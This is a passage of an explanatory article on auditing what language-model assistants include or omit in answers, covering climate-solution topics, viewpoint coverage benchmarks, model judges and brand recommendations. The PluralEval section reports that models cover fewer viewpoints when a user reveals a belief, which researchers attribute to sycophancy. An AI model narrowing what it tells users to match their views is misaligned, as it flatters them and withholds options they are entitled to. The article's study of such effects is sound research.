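The largest published effect is for renewable energy. Its shift for large post-trained models is 3.8, and since e^3.8 is 44.7, Peter and colleagues write that the topic is about 44.7 times more likely to appear. But 44.7 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If a base model mentions renewable energy in 5 per cent of answers, the odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 44.7 gives odds of 2.35, which correspond to a probability of 2.35/3.35, or 70 per cent. The topic has become 14 times more likely. The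 multiple depends heavily on the starting point:

| Share of base-model answers that mention the topic | Share after an odds ratio of 44.7 | Times more likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 31% | 31 |
| 5% | 70% | 14 |
| 20% | 92% | 4.6 |
| 50% | 98% | 2.0 |

A topic that already appears in more than 2.2 per cent of answers cannot become 44.7 times more likely, because its probability would exceed 100 per cent. Renewable energy is an obvious reply to a question about climate change, so the true multiple is probably far below 44.7. The change may still be large. A rise from 20 to 92 per cent of answers, for example, would make an occasional suggestion nearly automatic.

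The same mistake matters less for rare topics that became rarer. Nuclear energy has a shift of −2.0, which multiplies its odds by 0.135. If its probability started at 5 per cent, it would fall to 0.7 per cent, a sevenfold drop in both probability and odds.

### What post-training promoted and suppressed

Post-training made the climate answers less varied in every comparison, and larger post-trained models gave less varied answers than small ones. Renewable energy and energy efficiency came up more often after post-training. Social and political approaches such as collective action, alternative economic systems, and nuclear energy all came up less often. For instance, a base version of Gemma 2 answered one prompt by treating climate change as a problem of justice and calling for social and environmental transformation across society. After post-training, the same model recommended renewable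 energy and carbon capture.

The four commercial models mostly continued this pattern and often took it further, mentioning a topic in nearly every answer to a prompt or in none. Nuclear energy was a clear exception, which they mentioned much more often than the post-trained models from the eight families did. They also promoted carbon pricing more. The finding that post-training suppresses nuclear energy therefore holds for the eight families on average, but it can't be assumed to hold for AI models in general. Peter and colleagues did not test a base version of any of the four commercial models, so they could compare how often these models mention a topic but could not estimate how post-training changed them.

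They tested two remedies. In the first, a commercial model had to list 15 ideas, revise the list to make the ideas bolder and more distinct, and only then answer the original one-sentence question. This made the final answers more varied and renewable energy slightly less common. It also brought back some mentions of alternative economic systems, but for most prompts these stayed close to zero, and clean transport became rarer. The researchers scored only the final sentence, so the result reflects what the model selects after brainstorming. Someone who asked a chatbot for 15 ideas would see all 15, so asking for the list may widen the options users see much more than these scores suggest.

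The second remedy was ClimateGPT, which kept the widest spread of topics and stayed closest to the base models' mix, although it too tended to leave out alternative economic systems. The researchers take this as support for many specialised models instead of a few general ones, but one specialised model is weak evidence for that. ClimateGPT also differs from the others in age, size and training data, any of which could explain the result.

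To see whether the narrowing was limited to climate, Peter and colleagues repeated the audit with 64 prompts about poverty and homelessness. They compared the eight base models with the eight large post-trained ones, which gave 51,200 answers and 64 topics. Average spread was 0.71 in the base models and 0.59 in the post-trained ones. Universal basic income (a shift of 3.3) and job retraining (2.4) became more common, while landlord reform (−3.1) and pensions (−3.3) became rarer. If basic income and landlord reform had each started in 5 per cent of answers, these shifts would take basic income to 59 per cent and landlord reform to about 0.2 per cent. Because the researchers left out the small post-trained models, they can't separate the effect of post-training from the effect of size.

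The narrowing replicates, but its direction is harder to describe. Peter and colleagues interpret the climate results as a preference for technical fixes over social and economic change, yet post-training promoted universal basic income, which is a big economic change. Part of that rise may come from a change in wording, because the audit treats "universal basic income", "UBI" and "citizen dividend" as separate topics. A model that switched from "citizen dividend" to "universal basic income" would seem to have promoted one idea and suppressed another.

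### How far the climate result reaches

Every prompt in the study asks for one sentence about a best or recommended solution, so each answer has room for only a few of the 48 topics. Suppose a base model and its post-trained version would both cover the same eight solutions in a full-page answer. In one sentence, the base model mentions one or two of the eight, spread fairly evenly across answers, while the post-trained version nearly always mentions renewable energy. The audit would record one promotion and seven suppressions, yet people who asked for a full page would see no difference. The study measures which topics come first when space is short. This matters for people who want a quick answer, but the results are weak evidence of what a longer answer would contain.

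A difference in prompts also complicates the comparison between base and post-trained models. The researchers describe the prompts as identical, but base models continue text instead of following instructions, so the researchers gave them a passage to complete in the first person, beginning "If I had to describe". Text that starts this way on the internet may well lead into personal opinion, whereas an instruction to describe a solution calls for something closer to an encyclopedia entry. Some of the passion in the base models' answers could therefore come from the template. The base models also kept to the one-sentence limit less reliably, so some of their answers had room for more topics.

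All 64 prompts contain the word "concrete", and some models answered as if it meant the building material. When asked for the best concrete solution to survive climate change, a post-trained OLMo model described a reinforced concrete structure made with high-performance materials. One of the brainstorming runs proposed zero-carbon concrete mixes and new kinds of cement. The prompts differ only in three slots of a single sentence, so a quirk in the fixed wording affects all of them. An auditor can avoid this by collecting real questions from different people.

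The sampling settings may also exaggerate the contrast. At each step the software considered only the most likely words, taking just enough of them to make up at least 90 per cent of the probability, a method called *top-p sampling*. Suppose a base model gives four possible openings probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. The software keeps the first three. If post-training changes the probabilities to 91, 5, 3 and 1 per cent, it keeps only the first, and the other three never appear however many answers the auditor collects, even though their combined probability is 9 per cent. Companies may use similar settings in their products, so an auditor who wants to describe what a product's users see should copy its settings. The cut should be turned off if the aim is to describe what the model learned.

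The researchers chose cheaper commercial models because sampling the best models so many times would have cost too much. They questioned the models without web search or any information about the user, both of which can change the topics in an answer. The reversal on nuclear energy is a good reason to repeat the audit on each new model.

### How many answers support a claim of omission

Suppose an auditor asks an assistant the daughter's question about care homes 50 times, and home care never comes up. If home care appears in each answer with probability p, the chance that n independent answers all omit it is (1 − p)ⁿ. An option that appears in 5 per cent of answers will therefore be missing from all 50 about 8 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077).

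The auditor can also calculate how common home care could be without making 50 omissions in a row implausible. Setting (1 − p)⁵⁰ equal to 0.05 gives a p of 5.8 per cent, the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval. Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives nearly the same figure. So if none of the 50 answers mentions home care, it probably appears in fewer than about 6 per cent of the assistant's answers to this question. In a million such conversations, it could still appear in almost 60,000.

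| Answers, none of which mention the option | Upper 95% bound on how often it appears | Chance of missing an option that appears in 1% of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% |

Auditors who track many topics should expect some to seem omitted even though the model sometimes mentions them. If each of 48 topics had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in an answer, on average nearly four would be absent from a sample of 50 answers. A judge that misses some mentions makes this slightly worse: if it detects 94 per cent of them, the chance of finding no trace of a given topic rises from 7.7 to 9 per cent.

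If all 64 prompts are pooled, zero mentions in 3,200 answers would put the upper bound below 0.1 per cent. That bound is valid for the average over those 64 wordings, but users will write others. If the daughter's brother asked what to do about a mother who keeps falling, the assistant might mention home care every time, and collecting more answers to the original wordings would not reveal this. For claims about wordings in general, the sample size is 64. Even if those 64 had been a random sample of what users write, finding no mention of the topic in the answers to any of them would only show that fewer than about 5 per cent of wordings elicit it.

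An assistant can make people less likely to consider an option even if it still mentions that option sometimes. In the invented population used earlier, an assistant that showed home care to fewer than about 24 per cent of users reduced the share who considered it. If home care appeared in 6 answers out of 50, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 5 to 24 per cent, which would only just place the assistant below that threshold. Comparing two versions of a model takes more data. An auditor needs about 430 answers from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent in how often an option appears.

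These calculations apply to options that the auditor has named in advance. Ecologists have a related method for species that nobody has listed. They count the species they have seen exactly once, because a survey with many such species has probably missed many others. If 1,000 observations include 100 species seen only once, the chance that the next observation is of a new species is about 10 per cent.

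### The range of claims compared with web search

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, applied this method to factual claims. They asked 27 models about 155 subjects, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, using 200 prompt templates that people had written, such as requests for an essay. A language model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and software grouped claims that implied each other. For comparison, the researchers processed up to 40 of the top Google results for each subject in the same way.

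The researchers measured the range of claims by calculating the effective number of different claims, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. Four equally common claims give a score of 4. If one claim makes up 97 per cent of the total and three others make up 1 per cent each, the score is only about 1.2, because a reader would almost always see the same claim. The researchers also reduced the samples to equal completeness instead of equal size. Comparing equal numbers of answers would understate the difference between a repetitive model and a varied one, because the varied model is still producing new claims when sampling stops, long after the repetitive one has run out.

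Web search produced the widest range of claims, with an average score of 3,110. This was 18.7 per cent higher than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, and the true gap may be larger because the samples from the web were less complete than those from the models. Letting a model retrieve web pages before answering widened its range considerably. Larger models had a narrower range than smaller ones, as in the climate audit. Newer models had a wider range than older ones in every family except Qwen, so the range of claims has been widening over the past few years.

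This comparison concerns what a whole population could encounter. An individual wouldn't ask a chatbot about the Berlin Wall in 200 ways, and few people would read 40 pages about it. One long answer might expose a person to more claims than the first search result would, but the study doesn't test this. The score also counts false and trivial claims the same as important ones. The software failed to group about 14 per cent of the claims that belonged together. If it failed more often on web pages, whose many authors phrase things differently, some of the web's advantage would come from differences in wording.

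Wright and colleagues also found an omission that an English-speaking user would have trouble noticing. For subjects tied to eight countries, they checked which of the models' claims matched Wikipedia in English and which matched it in the local language. English Wikipedia was significantly better represented for five countries, and the local-language version for none.

### Election issues and personal details

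Agenda-setting research traditionally uses news coverage as its baseline. Geiß, a researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, applied this baseline to chatbots during Norway's 2025 election campaign, comparing how much emphasis chatbots, search engines and news websites gave to issues, candidates and parties. For conventional queries, all three emphasised very similar issues and candidates. The main difference was that chatbots gave the major parties roughly equal attention, while the news media concentrated on the largest ones.

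This is compatible with the narrower range of claims that Wright and colleagues found. A chatbot's answers can cover taxes, health and immigration in much the same proportions as newspapers do, yet contain fewer distinct claims about each. An audit that counts specific statements can therefore find narrowing that an audit of broad issues would miss.

When the queries contained personal details, such as the user's occupation or ideology, the chatbots shifted their emphasis significantly towards issues and parties specific to the query. A small survey of voters by Geiß suggested that chatbots had little influence on the campaign, because few people asked them about it and most of those who did asked conventional questions. That could change as more people use assistants that remember their occupation and opinions from earlier conversations.

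A shift of this kind can be helpful, since a nurse may well want to know what each party plans for hospitals. But audits that give the model no information about the user can miss the shift. Suppose a chatbot tells nurses only about hospitals, farmers only about subsidies, and everyone else about both. An audit with anonymous prompts would find both issues in every answer, even though nurses and farmers each see only one.

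Researchers can detect whether a model raises different topics with different users by assigning the users' personal details at random. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, randomly varied the user's political identity across 7,500 conversations with six deployed systems. He measured whether the systems answered and which side they took, not which topics they raised. All six adapted to the user on a trivial control question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but five held the same position for every user on climate change and Nazism. A model that keeps its position may still raise different topics, so the same design would be worth repeating with topics as the outcome.

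Adding ten user descriptions to the 64 climate prompts, with 50 answers each, would take 32,000 answers per model. This could still be affordable, at least for cheaper models. Peter and colleagues ran their smaller models on university computers and paid less than £50 in total for the larger models' answers, the keyword extraction and the embeddings.

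## Checking answers against a list of what could have been included

Peter and colleagues took their list of climate topics from the models' own answers, so the list can't reveal a solution that every model leaves out. To find such gaps, an auditor needs a *reference set*, an independently built list of topics, views or options that an answer could have included. For the daughter's question, the auditor might ask a hundred families what they considered when a parent started falling.

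### Coverage and validity

*Coverage* is the share of the reference set that an answer includes. If R is the reference set and A is the set of items in the answer, then

coverage = |A ∩ R| / |R|

where A ∩ R means the items that are in both sets. In this invented example, two answers each include four of the five options that the families considered:

| Option | Families who considered it | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
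| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care home | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Help at home | 50 | No | Yes |
| Moving in with a relative | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Sheltered flat | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Retirement village | 10 | Yes | No |
| **Coverage** | | 80% | 80% |
| **Coverage weighted by families** | | 71% | 94% |

Unweighted coverage counts the two omissions equally, although five times as many families considered help at home as considered a retirement village. Weighting options by how many families considered them corrects this, but popularity is only a rough guide to importance. Few families may think of asking a doctor whether the mother's tablets make her dizzy, yet that could end the falls and make a move unnecessary. Leaving it out would hardly lower an answer's weighted score.

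An answer could also reach full coverage by listing everything imaginable, so coverage needs to be paired with *validity*, the share of items in the answer that are defensible. Validity is |A ∩ V| / |A|, where V contains every defensible item, whether or not it is in the reference set. If Answer 2 also suggested a houseboat, a lighthouse and two benefit schemes that don't exist, its coverage would stay at 80 per cent but its validity would fall from 100 to 50 per cent. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research on how models represent disagreement, makes the same distinction, noting that a diverse answer can still include viewpoints that the relevant population doesn't hold.

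Nobody has a complete list of defensible items, so researchers use substitutes. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) check whether each of a model's responses is close in meaning to one that a person gave. In their example, four people suggest uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steers, making a swing and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using it as a lash. The model covers three of the four human responses, and two of its three responses match a human one. The third, the lash, is a workable use that the four people didn't mention. In the full study, 7 to 10 per cent of the responses from a second group of people fell outside the range set by the first group, compared with 2 to 6 per cent of the models' responses on average. This measure therefore rewards conventional answers, and researchers should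 read the outlying items before calling them invalid.

Repetition is another way to pad an answer. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to include more viewpoints by rewarding coverage of a reference set. When they didn't also reward distinct viewpoints, the answers kept getting longer. Adding that reward stopped the growth without reducing coverage. However, the rewards don't penalize a made-up viewpoint if it differs from the others.

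### Lists built from people's opinions

The *Overton window* is the range of views that a society treats as acceptable in public debate. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate that range for 60 contested questions and measure how much of it language models cover in their answers. Their test, OvertonBench, has 15 questions about political issues and 45 about subjects such as work, religion and family.

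The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of the questions in their own words, then rated from 1 to 5 how fully each of eight models' answers represented their view. Each person also voted on at least ten statements by other participants. Software grouped people who had voted alike, and the researchers counted each group as one viewpoint, so neither they nor a language model had to decide which statements expressed the same view.

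An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold that viewpoint give an average rating of at least 4. This is stricter than the researchers' initial definition, which requires only that most people with a view feel represented. If five people give ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, three feel fully represented, but the average is 3.4, so the viewpoint counts as missing.

A question about gun control produced six viewpoints. An answer that covered only support for stricter laws (61 per cent of participants) and a mixed position (5 per cent) would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighted by the number of people who hold each view, it would score about 0.66. The results across all 60 questions were:

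| | Each viewpoint counts equally | Weighted by number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Covered by at least one of the eight models | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| An answer that covers one viewpoint | 0.17 | – |
| An answer that covers only the largest viewpoint | – | 0.52 |

Individual models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Covering one viewpoint added 0.17 to a score on average, so a typical question had about six viewpoints and a typical answer covered a little over two. All eight models missed the remaining 31 per cent of viewpoints, a gap that comparing the models only with one another could not have revealed.

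Oddly, every model except DeepSeek V3 had a lower weighted score than an answer that satisfied only the largest group. The models may often fail to represent the majority view, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups may also give more varied ratings, which would make an average of 4 harder to reach. In a small group, one person's rating could decide whether the group's view counted as covered. Only about 60 people answered each question, so the 5 per cent with a mixed position on guns were about three people.

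The ranking of models also depends on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini came first in a pilot by Poole-Dayan and colleagues with 100 people and 30 questions. DeepSeek V3 came first in the full study, where o4-mini scored highest on the political questions but had the lowest weighted score on the others. All eight models date from late 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants.

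The researchers could compare coverage with other people's ratings of political slant for seven of the models. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted (correlation −0.41), but with only seven models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about a third of the time. Still, neutrality and coverage are clearly different, since a centrist answer can seem neutral because it leaves out minority views.

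### Lists built from discussions and reviews

The OvertonBench participants wrote their opinions at researchers' request, while *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1,200 existing Reddit threads. Its method, PluralEval, splits people's comments into single claims that don't overlap, then checks how many of them a model's answer covers. Models covered fewer claims when the user revealed a belief, which the researchers attribute to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. So someone who mentions an opinion in passing may see fewer alternatives to it.

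In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) built reference sets for 100 books from Goodreads reviews written in 2017 or earlier, before people could have used a chatbot to write them. For each book, they used 1,000 reviews to build the set and kept another 500 to compare with reviews by models. Software grouped sentences with similar meanings into *aspects*, such as complaints about the ending, and then grouped reviews that combined aspects in similar proportions into *perspectives*.

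A model can cover every aspect of a book and still miss most perspectives. Suppose some readers write only about a novel's ending, others only about its prose, and others a little about everything. A model that always gives one sentence each to the plot, the prose and the ending covers all the aspects but only the last perspective. Majer and colleagues found that some models and prompts came close to covering the full range of aspects, but the rarer aspects appeared much less often than in human reviews, and the models' reviews clustered around majority perspectives. Giving the model a different persona for each review made the reviews more varied.

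### One answer or many

OvertonBench scores one answer at a time, whereas the Goodreads study pools many. This choice can reverse which set of answers ranks as broader. Suppose five answers each mention a different one of five options, while another five all mention the same three. The first set covers 20 per cent of the list per answer but all of it when pooled, and the second covers 60 per cent either way. The per-answer figure is relevant to individual breadth and the pooled figure to collective breadth, so an audit should report both, along with how often each item appears.

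A batch of model responses should be compared with what people achieve in the same number of attempts. Yang and colleagues compared each model batch with an equally large sample of human responses, and measured how much of a separate human sample each covered. On the rope task, people covered 89 per cent. Five small open models averaged 21 per cent at a low *temperature* (the setting that controls how readily a model chooses less likely words) and 50 per cent at a higher one. At the higher temperature, the share of the models' responses within the human range fell from 97 to 92 per cent, so the extra breadth included some less conventional ideas, and perhaps some useless ones.

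The models fell furthest behind people on unusual responses in all three tasks, which also included naming unrelated words and writing Harry Potter stories. Each model added to a pool increased coverage by less than the one before, and the pool still covered less than the human sample. Asking several assistants may therefore add fewer new options than a user expects.

### What the list leaves out

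Any reference set reflects the people who contributed to it. OvertonBench represents English-speaking Americans, and PluralEval represents people who post on Reddit. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on how models represent disagreement and found only four that met their criteria for measuring coverage of human viewpoints, none of which compared countries or social groups. Discussion sites also contain irrelevant material. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), which presents another benchmark that draws on Reddit, acknowledges that loosely related comments can end up in the benchmark's expanded arguments.

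A small sample will often miss uncommon views, even if it is representative. If 1 per cent of Americans hold a view, the chance that none of 60 randomly chosen people hold it is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55 per cent. More than half of the lists made from samples of this size would omit that view, although millions of people share it. Even if one or two people in the sample held it, the software might merge them into a larger group.

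Surveying more families won't add an option to the list if none of them has heard of it, as might happen with an alarm pendant. An auditor could add suggestions from doctors and home-care workers, as well as any sensible options from the models' own answers. If the auditor records where each item came from, readers can recalculate the score without the items they distrust.

The same answer can also score well or badly depending on how finely the auditor divides the options. Suppose an answer includes a care home, a nursing home and a sheltered flat. If the auditor's list has two items, "moving out" and "staying at home", the answer covers 50 per cent of it. If the auditor splits "moving out" into those three kinds of home, coverage rises to 75 per cent. If the auditor instead keeps "moving out" as one item and splits "staying at home" into grab rails, an alarm pendant, a visiting carer and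 a live-in carer, coverage falls to 20 per cent.

Yang and colleagues varied how close two responses had to be to count as a match. On the rope task, the models' coverage ranged from 21 per cent of the human level under the strictest setting to 60 per cent under the loosest. The models stayed below the human level in every setting, so that finding is more reliable than any particular percentage. Auditors should choose the level of detail for matching answers before they see any, and report the score at a second level as a check.

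### Errors by model judges

Most large audits use a model to judge whether each answer includes each item on the list. In OvertonBench's automated version, Gemini 2.5 Pro uses a participant's written opinion and their ratings of other answers to the same question to predict how they would rate an answer. The resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human ones. But rank correlation compares only order, so a judge that halved every human score would still have a perfect rank correlation. The result therefore supports using the judge to choose between models more than it supports any claim that an answer covers, for example, 40 per cent of views.

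Fu and colleagues argue that the judge's original prompt favours an answer that takes one side over an answer that sets out several, because it asks whether a user would feel that the entire answer represents their own view. Their modified prompt asks whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the user's. If an answer describes six views fairly, with a paragraph on each, a judge might give it 2 out of 5 for every user under the original prompt and 4 under the modified one. Since 4 is the threshold for coverage, the answer's coverage would rise from zero to 100 per cent.

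The modified prompt comes closer to measuring exposure, because a user can consider a view even if it takes up only one paragraph. The original can reveal when an answer describes a view in terms its supporters wouldn't recognise. Fu and colleagues describe their version as an adjusted evaluation, not a replacement. Under it, GPT-5.4 scored 0.44 when they told it to cover several perspectives. That score can't be compared with the earlier models' 0.35 to 0.41, because the two sets of scores measure different things. The correlation of 0.88 doesn't apply to the modified prompt either.

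Judges also make mistakes in matching. When two views share many words with the question, software may treat them as the same or credit one sentence with covering several items. Fu and colleagues tested small language models on this task, counting a result as correct only if every match was right. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 92 per cent of cases when the answer had no more views than the list, but in only 11 per cent when the answer had at least as many views as a list of three. Software that allowed each item on the list only one match did much better, but that rule would give a sentence such as "a carer can visit or live in" credit for only one of its two options.

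A judge can be accurate overall and still produce a false finding. Suppose two assistants each mention home care in 20 per cent of their answers. The judge detects 95 per cent of the mentions in the first assistant's bullet points but only 75 per cent of those in the second assistant's paragraphs. It labels 97 per cent of all answers correctly, yet it reports mention rates of 19 per cent for the first assistant and 15 per cent for the second. With 2,000 answers from each, this false difference is highly statistically significant, and collecting more answers would make it look more certain without correcting the error.

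In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors change conclusions in social science. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models, producing 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos are further to the right on economics than Labour ones. The most capable models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 per cent of hypotheses, and smaller models for about half. A conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one the human labels supported, but human labels contain errors too.

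The risk ranged from 5 per cent for detecting humour to more than 65 per cent with some models for classifying ideology and framing, tasks closer to what topic audits do. The models missed real differences more often than they produced false ones. Errors were most common for results near the usual threshold of statistical significance, where the error rate approached 70 per cent.

The wording of the labelling prompt explained little of the variation in risk, so careful prompting offers little protection. But researchers who try several combinations of model and wording may find one that gives the answer they want. By choosing among the combinations they had tested, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false positive for 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses where no real effect existed. They recommend that researchers register their model and prompt in advance and report every combination they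 try. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. The corrections reduced false positives but made the tests miss many more real effects.

### What human validation should report

Studies usually give one figure for agreement between the AI judge and people. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) do somewhat better in *POW*, a study of which political positions models are willing to express, by giving two. They both labelled 248 essays, and their AI rater agreed with the human labels 90.3 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.81.

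Audits of omissions need more detail, because overall agreement can hide a useless judge. If home care appears in 5 per cent of answers, a judge that always marks it as absent will agree with people 95 per cent of the time. A validation report should therefore include:

- recall and precision for each important item, as well as the average that studies such as the climate audit give for their keyword extraction
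- the same figures for each model or condition in the comparison, which would expose the bullet-point problem
- how many answers people labelled, how they chose them, and whether the labellers could see the judge's decisions
- how well the human labellers agreed with one another
- whether the conclusion changes with another judge or a reworded prompt, a check that *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* calls prompt stability analysis.

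How answers are sampled for labelling matters most for rare items. An item that appears in 5 per cent of answers will come up about five times in a random sample of 100, which is too few to estimate recall. An auditor can add answers that a simple keyword search flags as relevant, but should also label some that neither the search nor the judge flagged, because those could contain mentions that both missed.

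## Auditing which options reach the shortlist

Suppose the daughter asks the assistant for care homes near her mother, and it names five of the perhaps one hundred within driving distance. Her chance of choosing a particular home from the list is the chance that the home is on it, multiplied by the chance that she picks it once she sees it. If half of readers would pick a certain home when they see it, but it appears in only 4 per cent of lists, 2 per cent of readers will choose it. A better description of the home could at most double that figure. She can choose a home that isn't on the list only if she hears of it some other way.

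Reference sets are easier to build for products than for opinions, because researchers can use market data to identify competing brands. Malthouse and colleagues used brand surveys and market shares to list the main competitors in five product categories, then checked which of those brands six models recommended.

### How often an option appears, and how high

The study uses two measures. *Brand Recommendation Probability*, written BRP@k, is the share of repeated lists in which a brand is among the first k names. *Mean Reciprocal Rank*, or MRR@k, also depends on the brand's position:

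MRR = (1/n) × Σ 1/rⱼ

Here n is the number of lists and rⱼ is the brand's rank in list j. First place scores 1, second place ½, third place ⅓, and a list without the brand scores 0.

Suppose an auditor collects 40 lists of care homes. Oakfield comes first in ten of them and is missing from the other 30, so its BRP@5 is 25 per cent and its MRR is 10/40, or 0.25. Riverside comes fourth in all 40, so its BRP@5 is 100 per cent, but its MRR is also 0.25. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor can divide MRR by BRP@5, which gives a home's average score in the lists that include it. This is 1 for Oakfield and 0.25 for Riverside. By convention, MRR scores first place five times as high as fifth, whether or not readers divide their attention that way.

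Malthouse and colleagues told each model that they were looking for a cordless drill, a hiking jacket, a coffee maker, cat food or a boat cruise, and asked for up to five brand names. The models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model received every request 40 times in fresh sessions, without web search or any information about the user. That produced 1,200 lists, or 240 per category.

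The same few brands dominated the lists. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in every list of cordless drills. Since a list holds at most five brands, no other maker can have appeared in any of the 240. Cat food shows the same pattern with five other brands. The researchers report it for cruises too, but those figures can't all be exact. Disney Cruise Line's MRR of 0.015 means it appeared in between 4 and 18 of the 240 lists, and each of those must have left out at least one of the five leading cruise lines.

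Many established brands received no recommendations, including Craftsman and Black+Decker drills, L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer jackets, and Braun and Philips coffee makers. By the same arithmetic as for missing topics, a brand missing from all 240 lists probably appears in fewer than about 1.2 per cent of answers to this request, averaged over the six models. For a single model, with 40 lists, the bound is looser, at about 7 per cent. The market shares for drills come from a 2017 survey, so some brands in the reference set may have lost market share since.

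Recommender systems in online shops tend to recommend products that are already popular. To see whether language models do too, Malthouse and colleagues compared each brand's mean reciprocal rank (MRR) in the models' recommendations with a survey measure of how readily consumers think of the brand. They found little relationship in most categories. Among cruise lines, Viking ranked high despite a survey score of 70, while Disney, which scored 111, hardly appeared. For drills and jackets, the models tended to recommend expensive brands.

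But Google search interest predicted prominence fairly well, with a correlation of 0.63, and it is arguably also a kind of popularity. The survey measure covers only leading brands, which makes any relationship harder to detect. So the study gives good evidence that a few brands take nearly all the places, but much weaker evidence about why. More searches for a brand might lead models to recommend it, or searches and recommendations might both reflect how much people write about it.

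### Leaving an option out and ranking it low

Someone who says more about her needs may get a different list. Malthouse and colleagues tested this with Craftsman and L.L.Bean, two brands that never appeared in response to requests without such details. They wrote 20 descriptions of shoppers for each category, such as a teacher who needs a tough, affordable jacket for school trips, and collected 240 lists per brand.

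| | Bare request | Shopper's needs | Brand's own marketing language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Craftsman: share of lists | 0% | 35.4% | 81.3% |
| L.L.Bean: share of lists | 0% | 5.4% | 88.5% |

The models evidently associate both brands with the right kind of product, since they name each brand when a prompt repeats its advertising. But few shoppers phrase their requests that way. An auditor who tested only whether a model could identify L.L.Bean would find no problem, even though about 19 of every 20 shoppers who described their needs wouldn't have seen the brand.

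The two brands also lose ground at different stages. Dividing a brand's MRR by the share of lists that include it gives its average reciprocal rank when it appears. With the shoppers' descriptions, this was 0.31 for Craftsman (0.108/0.354), so it typically came third or fourth, and 0.46 for L.L.Bean (0.025/0.054), which corresponds to second or third place. L.L.Bean's problem is almost entirely retrieval, because it ranks quite well in the few lists that include it, while Craftsman loses some ground in both retrieval and ranking. The percentages may not be typical, because the researchers picked these brands after the models had omitted them, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the prompts came from a general library or were written specially for these brands.

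In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) measured the two stages separately across many products. They took requests for advice from Reddit and used the products named in people's replies as the reference set. First they had Llama 3.3 70B list up to 40 plausible products for each request, and measured *coverage*, the share of requests for which the list included at least one product from the replies. Then they asked the model to choose one product from its own list, and counted how often that product was among those in the replies.

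| | Coverage | Chosen when covered | Overall agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars | 76.6% | 26.5% | 20.3% |
| Laptops | 95.5% | 47.0% | 44.9% |
| Headphones | 57.1% | 39.3% | 22.4% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Longer lists would hardly help for laptops, because even perfect coverage would raise agreement only to 47 per cent. For headphones, perfect coverage could raise agreement to 39 per cent if the model kept choosing at the same rate.

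The researchers detected little difference between asking the model to choose and taking the first name on each list. Taking the first name gave 25.1 per cent agreement for cars, 36.4 per cent for laptops and 16.3 per cent for headphones, and none of these figures was statistically distinguishable from the one for the model's choices.

Advice can be good even when agreement is low. If someone on Reddit suggested a Toyota Sienna and the model picks a Honda Odyssey, both may suit the family. The reference sets were also rough. When Hallak and colleagues had an AI assistant trace the 197 headphone entries back to the original comments, it classed 71 as fragments or things that aren't products, such as "Sony is", and only 52 as clear endorsements of a specific product. The requests date from 2019, so a model may sensibly recommend something newer.

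A request can make a product more likely to be named without bringing it onto the list. For a set of car requests, the researchers calculated how likely Llama was to write the name of a product from the replies, with and without the user's request. In 69 cases the product was not on the list of 40, but in 28 of those the request had still made its name more likely. A little more detail from the user might have brought some of these cars onto the list, as the shoppers' descriptions did for Craftsman.

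### Choosing from a supplied list

Hallak and colleagues also tested selection on its own by supplying the options. Each list contained one product from the replies and four popular products that the replies had not named. The models chose once without the user's request, when the researchers asked for the best product in general, and once with it, when they asked for the best product for this user. The results for GPT-5 look impressive at first:

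| | Without the request | With the request | Always pick the least popular option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars | 5.0% | 59.4% | 86.2% |
| Laptops | 16.4% | 54.0% | 64.3% |
| Headphones | 37.9% | 54.0% | 88.4% |
| Software | 1.8% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Computer hardware | 2.4% | 94.6% | 97.9% |

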